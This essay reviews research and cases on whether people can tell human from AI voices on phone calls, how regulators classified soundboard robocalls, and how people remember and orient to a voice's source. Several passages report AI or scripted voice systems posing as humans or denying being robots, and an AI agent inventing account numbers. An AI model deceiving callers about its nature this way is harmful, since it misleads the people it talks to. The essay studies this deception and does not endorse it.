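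Ready-made AI models were less accurate than people. Nine of them averaged 45% accuracy, and GPT-4o's audio model classified more than 99% of the scripted synthetic dialogues as human. A classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the 18 features was 96% accurate.

#### What the test left out

Several choices in the design should have made the systems harder to detect. Seven of the nine opening scripts in each language gave the system a human role, such as the speaker's mother or a taxi driver, and included an instruction not to mention its identity. The researchers discarded any conversation in which it did. They evened out the pauses between turns, which hid any slow responses. They also removed many of the human conversations with interruptions, because people interrupt each other in ways that many of the systems couldn't yet imitate. Even with most of the evidence from timing and overlap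 removed, the systems failed to pass as human, so an attentive caller at the time might have detected them more easily.

Callers also differ from the players in ways that could make a machine easier or harder to detect. Unlike the players, who could not ask anything, a suspicious caller can ask whatever she likes and keep going for longer than a minute. But the players only had to listen for machines, while most callers have a bill to query or a table to book. In the study by Malinka and colleagues, the Czech volunteers were busy with a quiz and did not remark on a fake voice message.

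The systems date from 2024 and 2025, so their pass rates don't show how the voice agents of late 2026 would do. A better experiment would have the judge talk with both a current agent and a person, unscripted and with natural timing. Jones and Bergen ran a typed version of this experiment, published as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). *HAL* (2026) draws on 557 games from their study, each of which pairs a conversation between two people with one between a person and a language model. If someone who can question a model can no longer identify it from its words alone, a caller has to rely on the voice and the timing, which engineers are now improving.

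### People who answer with recordings

Real calls are often harder to classify than the conversations in a Turing test, because a person and a machine may share the work. In December 2013 Michael Scherer, the Washington bureau chief of TIME magazine, answered a call from a cheerful woman selling health insurance. Miller and Nicks (2013) report in *Meet the Robot Telemarketer Who Denies She's A Robot* that he became suspicious and asked whether she was a person or a computer. She laughed and told him that she was real. But she did not understand when he asked which vegetable is in tomato soup, and when he asked what day it had been yesterday, she complained of a bad connection. Several reporters called her back over the next hour. She gave her name as Samantha West, and they decided that she was "definitely a robot" because she repeated her answers with exactly the same delivery.

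John Rasman, who worked for the company behind the calls, gave a different explanation in TIME's follow-up, *Robot Telemarketer Employer*. He said a person in a call centre outside the United States was operating Samantha by playing recorded lines. This let workers with strong accents screen possible customers before passing promising ones to agents in the US. That is only the company's account, and the reporters had not sensed a second person in the conversation.

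If Rasman was right, the reporters correctly heard that the voice was a recording but wrongly concluded that nobody was responding to them. They were partly right about the words, since a writer had fixed the lines in advance but an operator was choosing which ones to play. The soup question was a good test of whether the speaker could say something new, but it was a poor test of whether a person was there, because an operator who knows what is in tomato soup can't say so without a clip about tomatoes. The line about a bad connection may have been the closest reply the operator had.

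The idea that Samantha was a robot was hard to give up. The article that reports Rasman's explanation still describes her as so smartly automated that she could deny being a robot. An employee who had earlier told TIME that the company didn't use robot calls may have believed he was telling the truth.

#### How regulators classified soundboard calls

According to Rasman, Samantha West's calls were soundboard calls. US regulators had to decide whether such calls were robocalls, which telemarketers may generally make only to people who have agreed to them in writing. In 2009, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided they weren't, reasoning that an ordinary robocall has no live agent who "controls the content and continuity of what is said".

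The 2017 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* explains why FTC staff changed their minds. Consumers complained that the replies didn't fit their questions and that no operator stepped in to help. According to the FTC, this happened even to people who asked for a live agent. The staff also learned that some operators handled several calls at once. In November 2016 they announced that soundboard calls did "deliver a prerecorded message" and that the robocall rule therefore applied.

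In 2009 the staff based their reasoning on who was responding and choosing the words. In 2016 they relied mainly on what was making the sound, but the complaints show that their 2009 argument had also weakened. Live response is a matter of degree, since an operator with three conversations open can't follow all of them and each customer gets only part of the operator's attention.

The district court upheld the 2016 position, but an appeals court dismissed the industry's case in 2018 because the staff letter was not a final agency action that it could review (Justia's summary, *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, 2018). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which applies a separate law on phone calls, took a view similar to the 2016 position in December 2020 (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions from NorthStar Alarm*). Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, quotes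 a later FCC ruling that extends this reasoning to AI voices. A call that starts with an artificial or prerecorded voice is not exempt just because a live agent selects the clips. The FCC's test depends on the sound at the start of the call, so it puts a soundboard operator and an AI agent in the same category, although only the operator is a person.

The US government later sued Yodel Technologies, one of the companies that had petitioned the FCC. The FTC's complaint, *United States of America v. Yodel Technologies, LLC*, alleges that Yodel made over 1.4 billion calls between January 2018 and May 2021, sometimes more than 2.5 million in a day, and that all or many of them used soundboard software. Operators pressed keys to play questions such as "Can you hear me okay?", which kept people on the line until a live salesperson could take over.

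According to the complaint, these questions made it seem that consumers were talking to a live human instead of software. Anyone who believed that was wrong to think the voice was live, and also wrong if they thought the words were improvised. But they were right that a person was on the line at least some of the time. TIME's reporters had concluded the opposite from the same kind of call. The complaint is evidence of how the calls came across to regulators, but it is not a survey of what people believed.

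### AI services that rely on people

Google's booking service, Duplex, led people to mistake a human caller for an AI. Reporters tried it on restaurants in California for The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). At a Thai restaurant, the caller ID read "Google Assistant" and a man with an Irish accent asked for a table for two. When someone asked whether he was a robot, he said no and laughed. "It was perfectly human," the waiter, Jimmy Tran, said afterwards. The reporters were disappointed when Google told them the man worked in a call centre.

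At a nearby Korean restaurant, the caller really was software and introduced itself as Google's automated booking service. The manager, Jin Park, made it repeat the date and party size, then asked whether there would be any children. It replied, "I'm actually booking on behalf of a client, so I'm not too sure." Park was impressed and said it was like a real person talking.

Tran and Park gave their callers nearly the same compliment, but only Park's caller was a machine. People rarely praise a person for sounding human, so Tran probably thought he had heard an AI, as the reporters did. If so, he was wrong about what made the sound, who was responding and who chose the words. He was right that the caller was booking for someone else through Google. The voice can't have misled him, since it was an ordinary human voice. But he had the caller ID to go by, and the reporters had told the restaurants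 beforehand that they were testing Duplex.

His guess would have been reasonable on most Duplex calls. Google told the newspaper that a human started about 25% of the calls and intervened in about 15% of those the automated system started, so a person was involved in about 36% of calls (25% plus 15% of the remaining 75%). In the reporters' small test, people made three of the four successful bookings.

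People can also be involved without being heard. Presto Automation sold American fast-food chains a talking system that took drivers' orders, and promoted it as needing almost no human help. The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023) reported that off-site workers, in places such as the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of customer interactions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) charged Presto with making misleading statements about the product, and the company settled. In its order, the SEC found that workers abroad had processed the "vast majority" of orders. When Presto reported how many orders went through without human intervention, it counted only intervention by the restaurants' own staff.

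The SEC's case was about Presto's public statements, and there is little evidence of what drivers believed as they ordered. A driver who correctly recognized the voice as artificial would often have been wrong to assume that software was also handling her order. Asking a trick question would not have helped her much, because a sensible reply could have come from the software or from a worker in Manila. Presto later released a version without the remote workers. According to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, it could still pass an order to an employee in the restaurant if it got stuck. Customers might not have noticed the change in who was responding.

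### Workers whom callers take for machines

Rasman said the recorded lines were a way around foreign accents. Call centres can now alter the accent in the worker's own voice while he speaks. Sounding Out!, a blog about sound studies, describes Sanas's software as a filter that turns accented speech into Standard American English, and criticises the ambition to eliminate accents.

How customers judge such voices is an open question. If the software works well, a customer may not realise that a computer has altered the sound, but she will be right that a person is talking to her. If it works badly, she may think she has reached a bot. Delay makes this error more likely, because a caller who knows that machines are slow to answer could easily mistake a delayed worker for a machine. With a lag of 0.8 seconds, like that of the converter Nguyen and colleagues built, a customer would wait a full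 second on every turn to hear a worker who replies after the usual fifth of a second.

Callers also suspect that workers with unaltered voices are AI. Slashdot's *Call center workers are tired of being mistaken for AI* quotes a press report from June 2025 on call-centre agents in Australia, Canada, Greece and the United States whom customers had repeatedly taken for AI. Seth, an American who worked for the outsourcing company Concentrix, said that people asked him whether he was AI about once a week. One customer questioned him for around 20 minutes, asking about his hobbies and, when he mentioned fishing, the details of his equipment. Seth suspected that she was waiting "to see if I glitched".

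These anecdotes come from people who had a reason to complain, and they don't show how often the mistake happens. But there are good reasons to expect the mistake. One worker in the report mentioned customers who had to deal with an AI before they reached her, and someone who has just spent five minutes with a machine may well expect another. Similarly, listeners in the study by Lavan and colleagues doubted real voices more when they heard them among good clones.

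Call-centre work also makes people sound like machines. According to Anthropology News, call centres have long regulated and monitored how their operators talk. A manager might well demand several of the features that counted as machine-like in the test by Li and colleagues: clear pronunciation, precise and affirmative answers, complete sentences, and frequent thanks and apologies. An operator who hesitates, contradicts the customer and says "probably" sounds more human but may get a worse score from a supervisor.

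### How well callers' checks work

The table shows what a caller can expect from some common checks. The entries for AI agents assume a capable agent, and the entries for people assume a worker with a script.

| The caller's check | Plain recording | Soundboard operator | AI agent | Live worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Are you a robot?" | Carries on | Plays a denial, if there is a clip | Depends on its design and instructions | Says no |
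| Asks an unexpected question | Carries on | Deflects, or plays a clip that doesn't fit | Usually answers | Usually answers, but may return to the script |
| Asks the speaker to repeat an odd phrase | Carries on | Can't, except by breaking in with a live voice | Usually can | Can, but may refuse |
| Asks the same thing twice | Carries on | Gives an identical performance | Usually varies | Varies, except where the script is fixed |
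| Interrupts | Carries on | May stop the clip | Many can stop | Usually stops |
| Refers to something from earlier in the call | Carries on | Understands, but may have no suitable clip | Usually remembers | Usually remembers |

Every check identifies a plain recording. An unexpected question or an odd phrase also identifies a soundboard operator, if the caller remembers that a person may be choosing the clips. No check reliably distinguishes between the cases in the last two columns, which is the distinction most callers now care about.

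The direct question has a particularly poor record. Samantha West and the Irish caller both said they were not robots, and both laughed. The first answer was a recording that a person had apparently chosen to play, and the second was a man telling the truth, but the people who heard them were sceptical of both. (Whether AI agents answer the question honestly is a matter for the section on disclosure.)

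Questions about a speaker's private life are no better at telling a person from an AI agent. A language model can invent a fishing rod as easily as Seth can describe his. Even the 2025 systems kept track of short conversations well, so 20 minutes of consistent answers would not have shown whether the speaker was a person. A long interrogation might catch an agent in a contradiction, but people contradict themselves too. It also means treating the worker as a suspect for 20 minutes.

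Even an absurd mistake doesn't necessarily end a conversation. Radiolab (2024) played calls that the journalist Evan Ratliff had an AI agent make to customer service lines. He told it only to have a problem relevant to the company it was calling, and it made up the rest. On one call it gave its account number as 123456789. The worker said there was no such account, so the agent offered 987654321. In another clip the agent asked "What's up?", and the worker asked how his friend was doing today. The recordings aren't enough to tell whether these workers believed they were talking to an odd customer, or suspected a machine and stayed polite because politeness was their job.

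In the test by Li and colleagues, listeners learned more from breath, rhythm and emphasis than from the content of the replies. The open-ended questions that Barrington and colleagues recommended may bring out these vocal cues. But a tired worker with a script may sound flat, and engineers can make a machine say "um", as Duplex already did in 2019.

A listener can check who a voice speaks for without judging the voice itself. Our patient could hang up, call the hospital on the number in her appointment letter and ask whether it had phoned her. The receptionist could confirm that the instructions came from the hospital, even if neither of them knew whether a nurse or a machine had read them out. Ringing back the number the call came from is not enough, since TIME's reporters did that and got Samantha West again.

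## Remembering who or what said something

A patient who rings the hospital to ask about an earlier call is relying on memory. She may remember that she has to stop eating at midnight but be unsure whether a nurse, a machine or her sister told her. Psychologists call her memory of the instruction "item memory" and her memory of where it came from "source memory". Source memory is generally harder, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*.

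Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out the framework that still dominates research on the subject. In their account, people infer a memory's source from the features of the original event that they remember, because the memory carries no label recording its source. Useful features include sensory details (such as the pitch of a voice), the time and place, the emotion the person felt, and traces of what she was thinking. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers how a news story sounded but can't recall any pictures will probably conclude that she heard it on the radio.

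The inference depends on what people expect memories from different sources to be like. In an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell explain that memories of real events usually have more sensory detail than memories of imagined ones, which contain more traces of the effort of imagining. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so the same process that usually leads people to the right source sometimes leads them to the wrong one, and it feels much the same in both cases.

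Most of these judgements are quick. If a patient remembers a warm voice and a medical instruction, "the nurse" may come to mind. She could also reason it out, perhaps by recalling that the phone rang at nine in the evening, when the clinic is closed. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people are more likely to make this effort when a mistake would have consequences. This patient has little reason to, because she has to stop eating at midnight whoever told her.

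Psychologists distinguish three kinds of source judgement, which *Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex* defines by the sources a person has to tell apart. The patient might face all three after one call:

- External source monitoring separates two sources outside oneself. Did the nurse or the automated system tell me to stop taking iron tablets?
- Internal source monitoring separates two things that one did or thought oneself. Did I tell the caller about my insulin, or did I only mean to?
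- Reality monitoring separates what came from outside from what came from one's own mind. Did the caller say I could drink water, or did I assume it?

People often remember hearing something they only inferred, even when they listened carefully. In *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson describes an experiment in which people heard a story about a spy who threw a secret document into the fireplace. Many later claimed to have heard that the spy burned it, which the story only implied. Similarly, a patient who hears a voice say "nothing to eat after midnight" could later remember it telling her not to drink either.

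Deciding afterward whether a caller was a person or an AI system is external source monitoring. A listener's wrong answer is a failure of memory only if she identified the caller correctly during the call.

### Remembering a voice that never said the word

People remember something of how words sounded. *Voice Congruency Facilitates Word Recognition* reviews experiments in which listeners recognised a spoken word more quickly and accurately when they heard it again in the same voice. But people can falsely remember a voice saying a word that nobody said.

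Many people who hear a list such as "thread, haystack, sharp" later falsely remember hearing "needle", because the list made them think of it. Roediger, McDermott and colleagues (2004) used this well-known effect in *Illusory recollection of voices* to study memory for who said something. They played people such lists in one of two voices, and later asked them which words they had heard and in which voice.

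In the first experiment, one voice read each list, and listeners then took a written test. They often attributed the missing word to the voice that had read the related list, although they were free not to name a voice. This mistake is reasonable, because a man who read all the other sewing words probably read "needle" too. In the second experiment, the two voices took turns within each list, so neither was linked to the missing word. Listeners still frequently attributed the word to one of them, though they were fairly accurate about the words they had really heard.

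The last two experiments played the test words aloud. When one voice had read the whole list, listeners tended to name that voice, whichever voice they heard at the test. When the list had mixed voices, they tended to name the test voice, even for words that had really been on the list. People seem to have relied on the pattern in the original lists if there was one, and otherwise on the voice they were hearing.

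The listeners may not have been knowingly guessing, either. In another experiment, listeners heard words in a man's or a woman's voice and later had to say who had spoken each one. They were asked to answer "male" or "female" only if they clearly recollected the speaker, and otherwise to say that they didn't remember. They said they didn't remember equally often whether the test word came in a matching voice, a different voice or no voice. But the test voice did lead them to falsely recollect some words as having been spoken in that voice.

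All these voices were human, and the lists were designed to cause errors. If the effect carries over to AI voices, though, asking patients aloud what they remember could distort their answers. If a member of the hospital's staff phoned and asked, "Did a nurse or our automated system tell you to stop eating?", hearing the instruction again in a human voice could lead some of them to remember a nurse saying it, so a written question would be safer.

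### Forgetting that a source was AI

Most research on memory for AI sources has used text. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, asked whether people keep track of AI authorship when nobody has told them to. They had 101 German speakers imagine preparing for a pub quiz by looking things up online. Participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with content written by AI, such as ChatGPT, and three with content written by people, such as an online encyclopedia. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites.

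After another task, participants took a surprise test. It mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones, and participants had to identify each statement as new or name the website it had come from.

Someone who has forgotten that a fact about volleyball came from ChatGPT may still remember that it came from an AI site, and so wrongly answer "Gemini" when asked for the source. If people often remember the category but not the site, they should confuse AI sites with one another more than with human ones. But "Gemini" could also be a pure guess. To separate partial memory from guessing, Metzger and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats each answer as the end of a path through several mental steps and estimates how often people take each branch.

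| Symbol | Probability that a person... | AI sites | Human sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | recognises an old statement (or knows that a new one is new) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| c | remembers the exact website, having recognised the statement | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| d | remembers the category, having forgotten the website | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| b | guesses that a statement is old, having failed to recognise it | 0.45 | 0.45 |
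| a | guesses an AI site, with no memory of the source | 0.51 | 0.51 |

It helps to follow 1,000 statements from AI sites through the tree. People recognise 790 of them. They remember the exact website for about 8, and the category for none of the other 782. So they guess, and 51% of the time they guess an AI site, which adds 399. Of the 210 statements that they don't recognise, they guess that about 95 are old and assign 48 of these to an AI site. That makes 455 in all, or 45.5%. As a formula, the share is:

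D[c + (1 − c)(d + (1 − d)a)] + (1 − D)ba

Of 1,000 statements from human sites, people again recognise 790. They remember the website for about 40 of these and the category for another 90. They guess the source of the other 660, and wrongly choose an AI site for 337. Unrecognised statements add the same 48 attributions to AI sites, for a total of 385, or 38.5%.

People attributed 45.5% of the AI statements to an AI site, but also 38.5% of the human ones. They called about 12% of each kind new. Among the statements they thought they had seen before, they chose the right category 51% of the time for AI sites and 56% for human sites, where guessing would give 50%. This is a d′ of about 0.20 on the scale used for listening tests.

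The estimate of 0.12 for human sites is reliably above zero, but the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance, since their standard errors are 0.05 and 0.06. The results therefore don't establish that people remember human sources and forget AI ones.

Memory for the individual websites was also poor. The published values imply that, among statements they thought were old, participants named the exact site for about 18% of the AI statements and 22% of the human ones. Guessing among six sites would give about 17%. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have paid attention to the sources. They were reading 84 pieces of trivia for an imaginary quiz and had no obvious reason to note where each came from. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn what a source told them without keeping track of whether it was AI, but it doesn't show that AI authorship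 is especially easy to forget.

People can also lose track of an explicit label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an online experiment, some participants read texts with a label naming an AI source. When the researchers asked about it afterwards, 58.5% of them said that the text had given no source. Another 135 people, about 35% of the group, correctly said that it was ChatGPT or an AI. Some of the rest had probably never noticed the label, which isn't the same as forgetting it, but a single question at the end can't separate the two. (Whether repeating a notice helps is a matter for the section on disclosure.)

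### Losing track of one's own ideas

People can also forget whether an idea was their own or a machine's. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people in the US and UK to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. They produced 40 short ideas, half of them with a chatbot, and then wrote a sentence about each one, again with the chatbot half the time. When they used the chatbot for an idea, they could paste and trim its words but not type their own.

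About a week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself. Fewer than one in ten had guessed the study was about memory. The table gives the estimated accuracy of their answers.

| Who produced the idea | Who produced the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
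|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Participant alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Accuracy fell most when the person and the chatbot had both contributed to the work. It was 37.7%, well below the 50% that guessing would produce, so people weren't simply unsure. When they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they claimed it as their own more than 60% of the time.

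The design of the test suggests why. Participants saw the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% said they used clues in the writing such as tone, grammar or length. Someone who recognises her own way of writing will naturally assume the idea was hers too. This would also explain why people did better when the chatbot supplied both the idea and the sentence, since the style of the sentence suggested AI and that was the right answer for both. Their score of 79.3% may therefore depend less on memory than it appears to. Listeners in the last experiment by Roediger and colleagues similarly relied on the voice they were hearing at the test.

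Zindulka and colleagues fitted their own processing tree. It suggests that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they didn't remember, they guessed "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences, so they leaned towards claiming ideas as their own and crediting sentences to the AI. These values are averages over all four ways of working, so they don't show the large differences in the table.

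Goffman's role of author could be split here between one party who supplied the idea and another who chose the words. People were better at remembering who had chosen the words than who had supplied the idea.

Participants had little sense of how badly they were doing. Their accuracy about the source of an idea was 55 percentage points lower when they had written a sentence about a chatbot's idea than when they had done everything themselves, but their average confidence fell only from 85 to 80 out of 100. In the mixed cases, confidence did not predict accuracy.

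The participants worked by typing, and they were remembering what they had made rather than what they had heard. With speech, a patient might talk to a voice agent about when to take her tablets, then explain the plan to her husband in her own words. A week later, she may believe that she worked it out herself. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, but it might matter if the plan turned out to be wrong and the hospital wanted to know where it came from.

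### Do people remember less of what a computer voice tells them?

Experiments with synthetic voices have mostly tested whether people remember what was said. In *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning*, Crompton, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people aged 66 to 79 to draw routes on a map by following spoken directions. Each participant did this with two partners, one supposedly a research assistant called Rosie in the next room and the other a voice-based computer system.

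Both partners were actually controlled by an experimenter next door, who pressed keys to play prepared clips, much like the operator of a soundboard call. Rosie's clips were recordings of a Scottish woman, and the computer's were synthetic. Both gave the same directions, which deliberately left out details so that participants would have to ask questions. All 24 participants believed Rosie was real. The study has no younger group because none of the younger people in a pilot test believed this.

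Participants drew each route three times with the partner's help, then redrew it from memory straight away, an hour later and a week later. They took about as long and spoke about as often with both partners. But their memory scores were about 3 points out of 36 lower for the computer's routes (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.2), whereas a week's delay lowered scores by nearly 10 points. The gap between partners did not change significantly over time, which suggests that people learned the computer's routes less well to begin with, rather than forgetting them faster. They also rated the computer's descriptions lower than Rosie's (5.3 against 6.7 out of 7), although the words were the same.

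Crompton and colleagues attribute the difference in recall to what people believed about their partner. But the voice changed along with the belief, so either could have caused the difference. The instructions also differed. Participants were told that Rosie's script might be vague and that they should ask her for more information, which could have made them more forgiving of her directions.

*It's Alive! Animate Sources Produce Mnemonic Benefits* (Snoddy, Silliman and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to separating the effect of a voice from the effect of what listeners believe about it. In the first experiment, 51 students heard one list of words in a human voice and another in a computer voice. They recalled 28.8% of the human list and 20.3% of the computer list. In the second, 95 students heard the same synthetic voice, but the researchers told some of them that it was human and the others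 that it was a computer. Those told it was human recalled 21.6% of the words, and the others recalled 20.2%. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between the groups by a little over four to one.

This suggests that the effect came from the sound of the voice rather than the belief. However, the students in the second experiment were only moderately convinced by what the researchers had told them (median rating 3 out of 5), whereas everyone in the Map Task believed in Rosie. A stronger belief might have had a stronger effect. The first experiment also used only one human speaker and one computer voice, so the human speaker may just have been easier to remember. Students rated the human speaker's words as clearer, though their clarity ratings did not predict how much they recalled.

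Other results are mixed. *Investigating the Effect of Synthetic Voice Naturalness on Gist Memory* used lists of related words, like those in the "needle" experiments, and found similar accuracy for a natural-sounding synthetic voice and a robotic one. Accuracy was lower for both than for human readers in earlier research, but comparisons across studies are rough. But Crompton and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with the same speech synthesis system where people remembered the names of medicines equally well from synthetic and human speech.

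The evidence on whether beliefs about the source affect memory is just as divided. Crompton and colleagues cite work in which people remembered list items better if they thought another participant, rather than a computer, had recalled them. In *Reluctance against the machine*, errors in a memory test were no more common with a supposed computer partner than with a supposed human one. However, the task was online and had no voice, and most people in the "human" condition said afterwards that they had been dealing with a computer.

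I expect the sound to matter less as synthetic voices improve. The first experiment by Snoddy and colleagues used Apple's built-in screen-reading voice, and the Map Task used a system called Festival. Neither sounds much like the clones that listeners now mistake for people. If belief turns out to matter, better voices alone won't remove the gap, because a patient who knows she is talking to a machine may still pay less attention to it.

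### What should happen when the voices sound alike

No published experiment seems to have played people both AI and human voices and asked them days later which was which. Roediger et al. tested memory for human voices, while Metzger et al. and Zindulka et al. used text. The Map Task measured how well people remembered a route, not who had described it. The following is therefore a prediction from the source monitoring framework and could be wrong.

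The more an AI voice resembles a human one, the worse we should expect people to be at remembering which they heard, even if they knew at the time. Johnson and Mitchell list similarity between sources as a cause of error, because a feature that two sources share doesn't help people tell them apart. A patient who heard a flat, robotic voice on Monday can remember on Thursday how it sounded and work out that it was an AI. If the voice was as convincing as the clones in the study by Lavan and colleagues, the remembered sound would fit a nurse equally well.

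She would then need some other feature to identify the source. She might remember an announcement at the start of the call, or thinking how odd it was to discuss her bowels with a computer. But the announcement helps only if she recalls it together with the instruction, and she heard the two at different moments. Her memory of the instruction itself should suffer much less, so she could follow it correctly and still be wrong about who gave it.

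The content of the calls also makes it harder to remember who said what, because people confuse sources that say similar things as well as sources that sound alike. A hospital's agent gives much the same advice as its nurses because both follow the same guidelines. Older patients should have the most trouble, since Johnson and Mitchell report that older adults find source monitoring harder than students do, particularly when the sources are alike.

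When a patient can't remember the source, she is likely to infer it from what she expects. Someone who has always had medical advice from people will tend to remember a nurse. If hospitals automate nearly all of these calls, a patient might instead remember a real nurse as the machine. If a clone of her daughter's voice reads her reminders, she may come to remember her daughter telling her to take the tablets, because the voice fits her daughter better than any stranger or machine.

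There are reasons to doubt the prediction. Talking to a machine may be more memorable than reading a website. Metzger and colleagues point out that earlier research using their method found that people spontaneously sort speakers by gender and age, and they might come to sort voices on the phone into human and AI as well. Listeners also remember individual voices in some detail. In one experiment that *Voice Congruency Facilitates Word Recognition* reviews, hearing a word again helped only if the voice was identical, not just of the same gender, though a second experiment found some benefit from a similar voice. A patient who often hears from the same agent could learn that its voice belongs to a machine, however human it sounds.

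A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could phone people with the same instructions, using a nurse for half and an AI agent for the other half, and vary how human the agent sounded. Every caller would say truthfully whether it was a human or an AI. At the end of the call, the researchers would ask each person who or what had been speaking, and a week later they would ask again in writing. If each person took several calls, from more than one nurse and more than one agent, the researchers could use a processing tree to estimate how many correct answers came from memory and how many from the assumption that hospitals employ nurses to make their calls.

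## Which speaker people hear, and whom they hold responsible

A patient who knows that a machine is calling her still has to work out who is talking. It might be the phone in her hand, an assistant with a name, the programmers who built it, the hospital, or an outside company the hospital pays. Researchers use the term "source orientation" for whom or what a user thinks she is communicating with. Solomon and Wash (2014), in *Human-What Interaction?*, argue that people can't engage with all the possible sources at once, so they orient to only some of them.

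Researchers have studied source orientation by observing how people react and by asking them, and the two methods can give different answers. For example, a patient might correctly say that the hospital's software called her, but have reacted throughout the call as if she were talking to a pleasant woman called Ava.

### The voice or the box

*Voices, Boxes, and Sources of Messages* (Nass and Steuer, 1993) relied on students' reactions. A computer tutored 88 students, who then heard an evaluation of the tutor's performance. The evaluation either praised or criticised the tutor, in the tutor's voice or a different one, and from the tutor's computer or a different one. This 2 × 2 × 2 design had about 11 students in each of its eight combinations.

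People trust praise from somebody else more than self-praise, so the researchers could infer how many speakers the students had heard without asking them. If students find praise of the tutor more convincing in a second voice, they are treating that voice as somebody else. The same reasoning applies to a second computer.

The students treated a new voice as a new source even when it came from the same machine, and a familiar voice as the same source even when it came from a different one. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), a conference paper from the same line of research, also reports that people treated different voices as distinct agents and judged criticism of others less friendly than self-criticism, as they would with people.

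The computer itself may still matter, though. In an early press release from the Stanford University News Service, Nass mentioned another experiment in which two computers shared one voice and each still had a social role. Nass and Steuer split 88 students into eight groups, so they could have missed a modest effect of the computer.

According to *Imagine this smart speaker to have a body* (Carolus and Wienrich, 2022), desktop computers in early research on talking devices played pre-recorded human speech. Two recorded voices normally belong to two people, so a student who hears two speakers is right about where the sound originally came from.

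*The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech* (Lee and Nass, 2004) used synthetic voices that were obviously artificial. Forty students visited a mock bookselling website and listened to five favourable reviews of each of three novels. Half heard one male voice read everything, and the other half heard five male voices, one for each review of a novel. Three of the five voices came from a single program and differed only in settings such as pitch and speed.

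Students who heard five voices felt more strongly that real reviewers were talking to them than students who heard one (4.26 against 2.83 on a ten-point scale). They also thought more highly of the books (5.63 against 4.51) and expected other readers to do the same. Lee and Nass then repeated the experiment with 40 new students, who first read how text-to-speech works and made a demonstration program speak a sentence of their own in various voices. The results hardly changed, and the books scored 5.64 with five voices and 4.66 with one.

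So a little technical knowledge doesn't stop people from responding to several synthetic voices as if they were several speakers. But the reviews came from several real Amazon customers, and the five voices may have reminded students of that. One of the questions about the reviewers' presence was how easily students could tell them apart, which is easier when each has a different voice. The effect on students' own opinions of the books was also barely statistically significant in each experiment.

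### The computer or its programmer

People who react to a computer as a speaker might have a human in mind, such as the programmer who wrote its lines. *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) reports two studies that tested this. In the first, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people already had a programmer in mind, both groups should have reacted the same way, but they reacted differently. The groups also reacted differently in the second study, which replaced the programmer with a "networker", a person supposedly communicating through the computer.

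Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source of information. Their results are good evidence against the idea that users are silently addressing a programmer, but weaker evidence about what they are doing instead. A person might react differently to "the computer" because she treats it as a social being, or because she treats it more like a tool. Shechtman and Horowitz also told some people that their partner in a scripted text conversation was a program, and others that it was a person next door. They presented the experiment as a challenge to the view that the two kinds of conversation are similar.

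Neither of Sundar and Nass's comparisons included a company, which is often the most important candidate for a voice agent. People can take a distant company into account when they are told about it. In *Where in the cloud is my data?*, Sundar, Cho and Kim (2019) found that people reacted better to a cloud service, which stores their data on a company's remote servers, when the host was well known. But people deliberate more when deciding whether to trust a company with their files than when answering a voice, and someone who cares about the company beforehand may forget about it once the conversation starts.

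### What people say when researchers ask

For *Voices in and of the Machine*, Guzman (2019) interviewed people who used assistants such as Siri on their phones. The interviewees thought they were talking with technology rather than with a human, but they disagreed about which technology. Some heard the voice of the phone itself, while others heard a separate assistant inside it.

This difference could matter when someone replaces her phone. If she hears an assistant in the phone, she can treat it as the same speaker on the new one, as the students in Nass and Steuer's study did with a voice that moved between computers. If she hears the phone itself, she may feel that she is starting again with a stranger. The company that runs the service stays the same either way, but neither description includes it.

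A person's answer can also change from one moment to the next. Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, put Amazon Echo Dot speakers in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 who had never used a voice assistant, and studied them for three weeks. The participants sometimes saw Alexa, Amazon's assistant, as an object and sometimes as something like a person. Their view varied with how long they had had the speaker, where it stood in the house, how it responded and whether they wanted company. A single questionnaire could miss these shifts, though a study of seven people can't show how common they are.

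Carolus and Wienrich used drawings instead of questions. They showed 60 people, nearly all students, an Amazon or Google smart speaker and asked them to imagine that it had a body and draw it. People most often drew humans and humanoid robots. Because the instructions told them to imagine a body, the drawings are better evidence of what kind of speaker people can picture than of whether they normally picture one.

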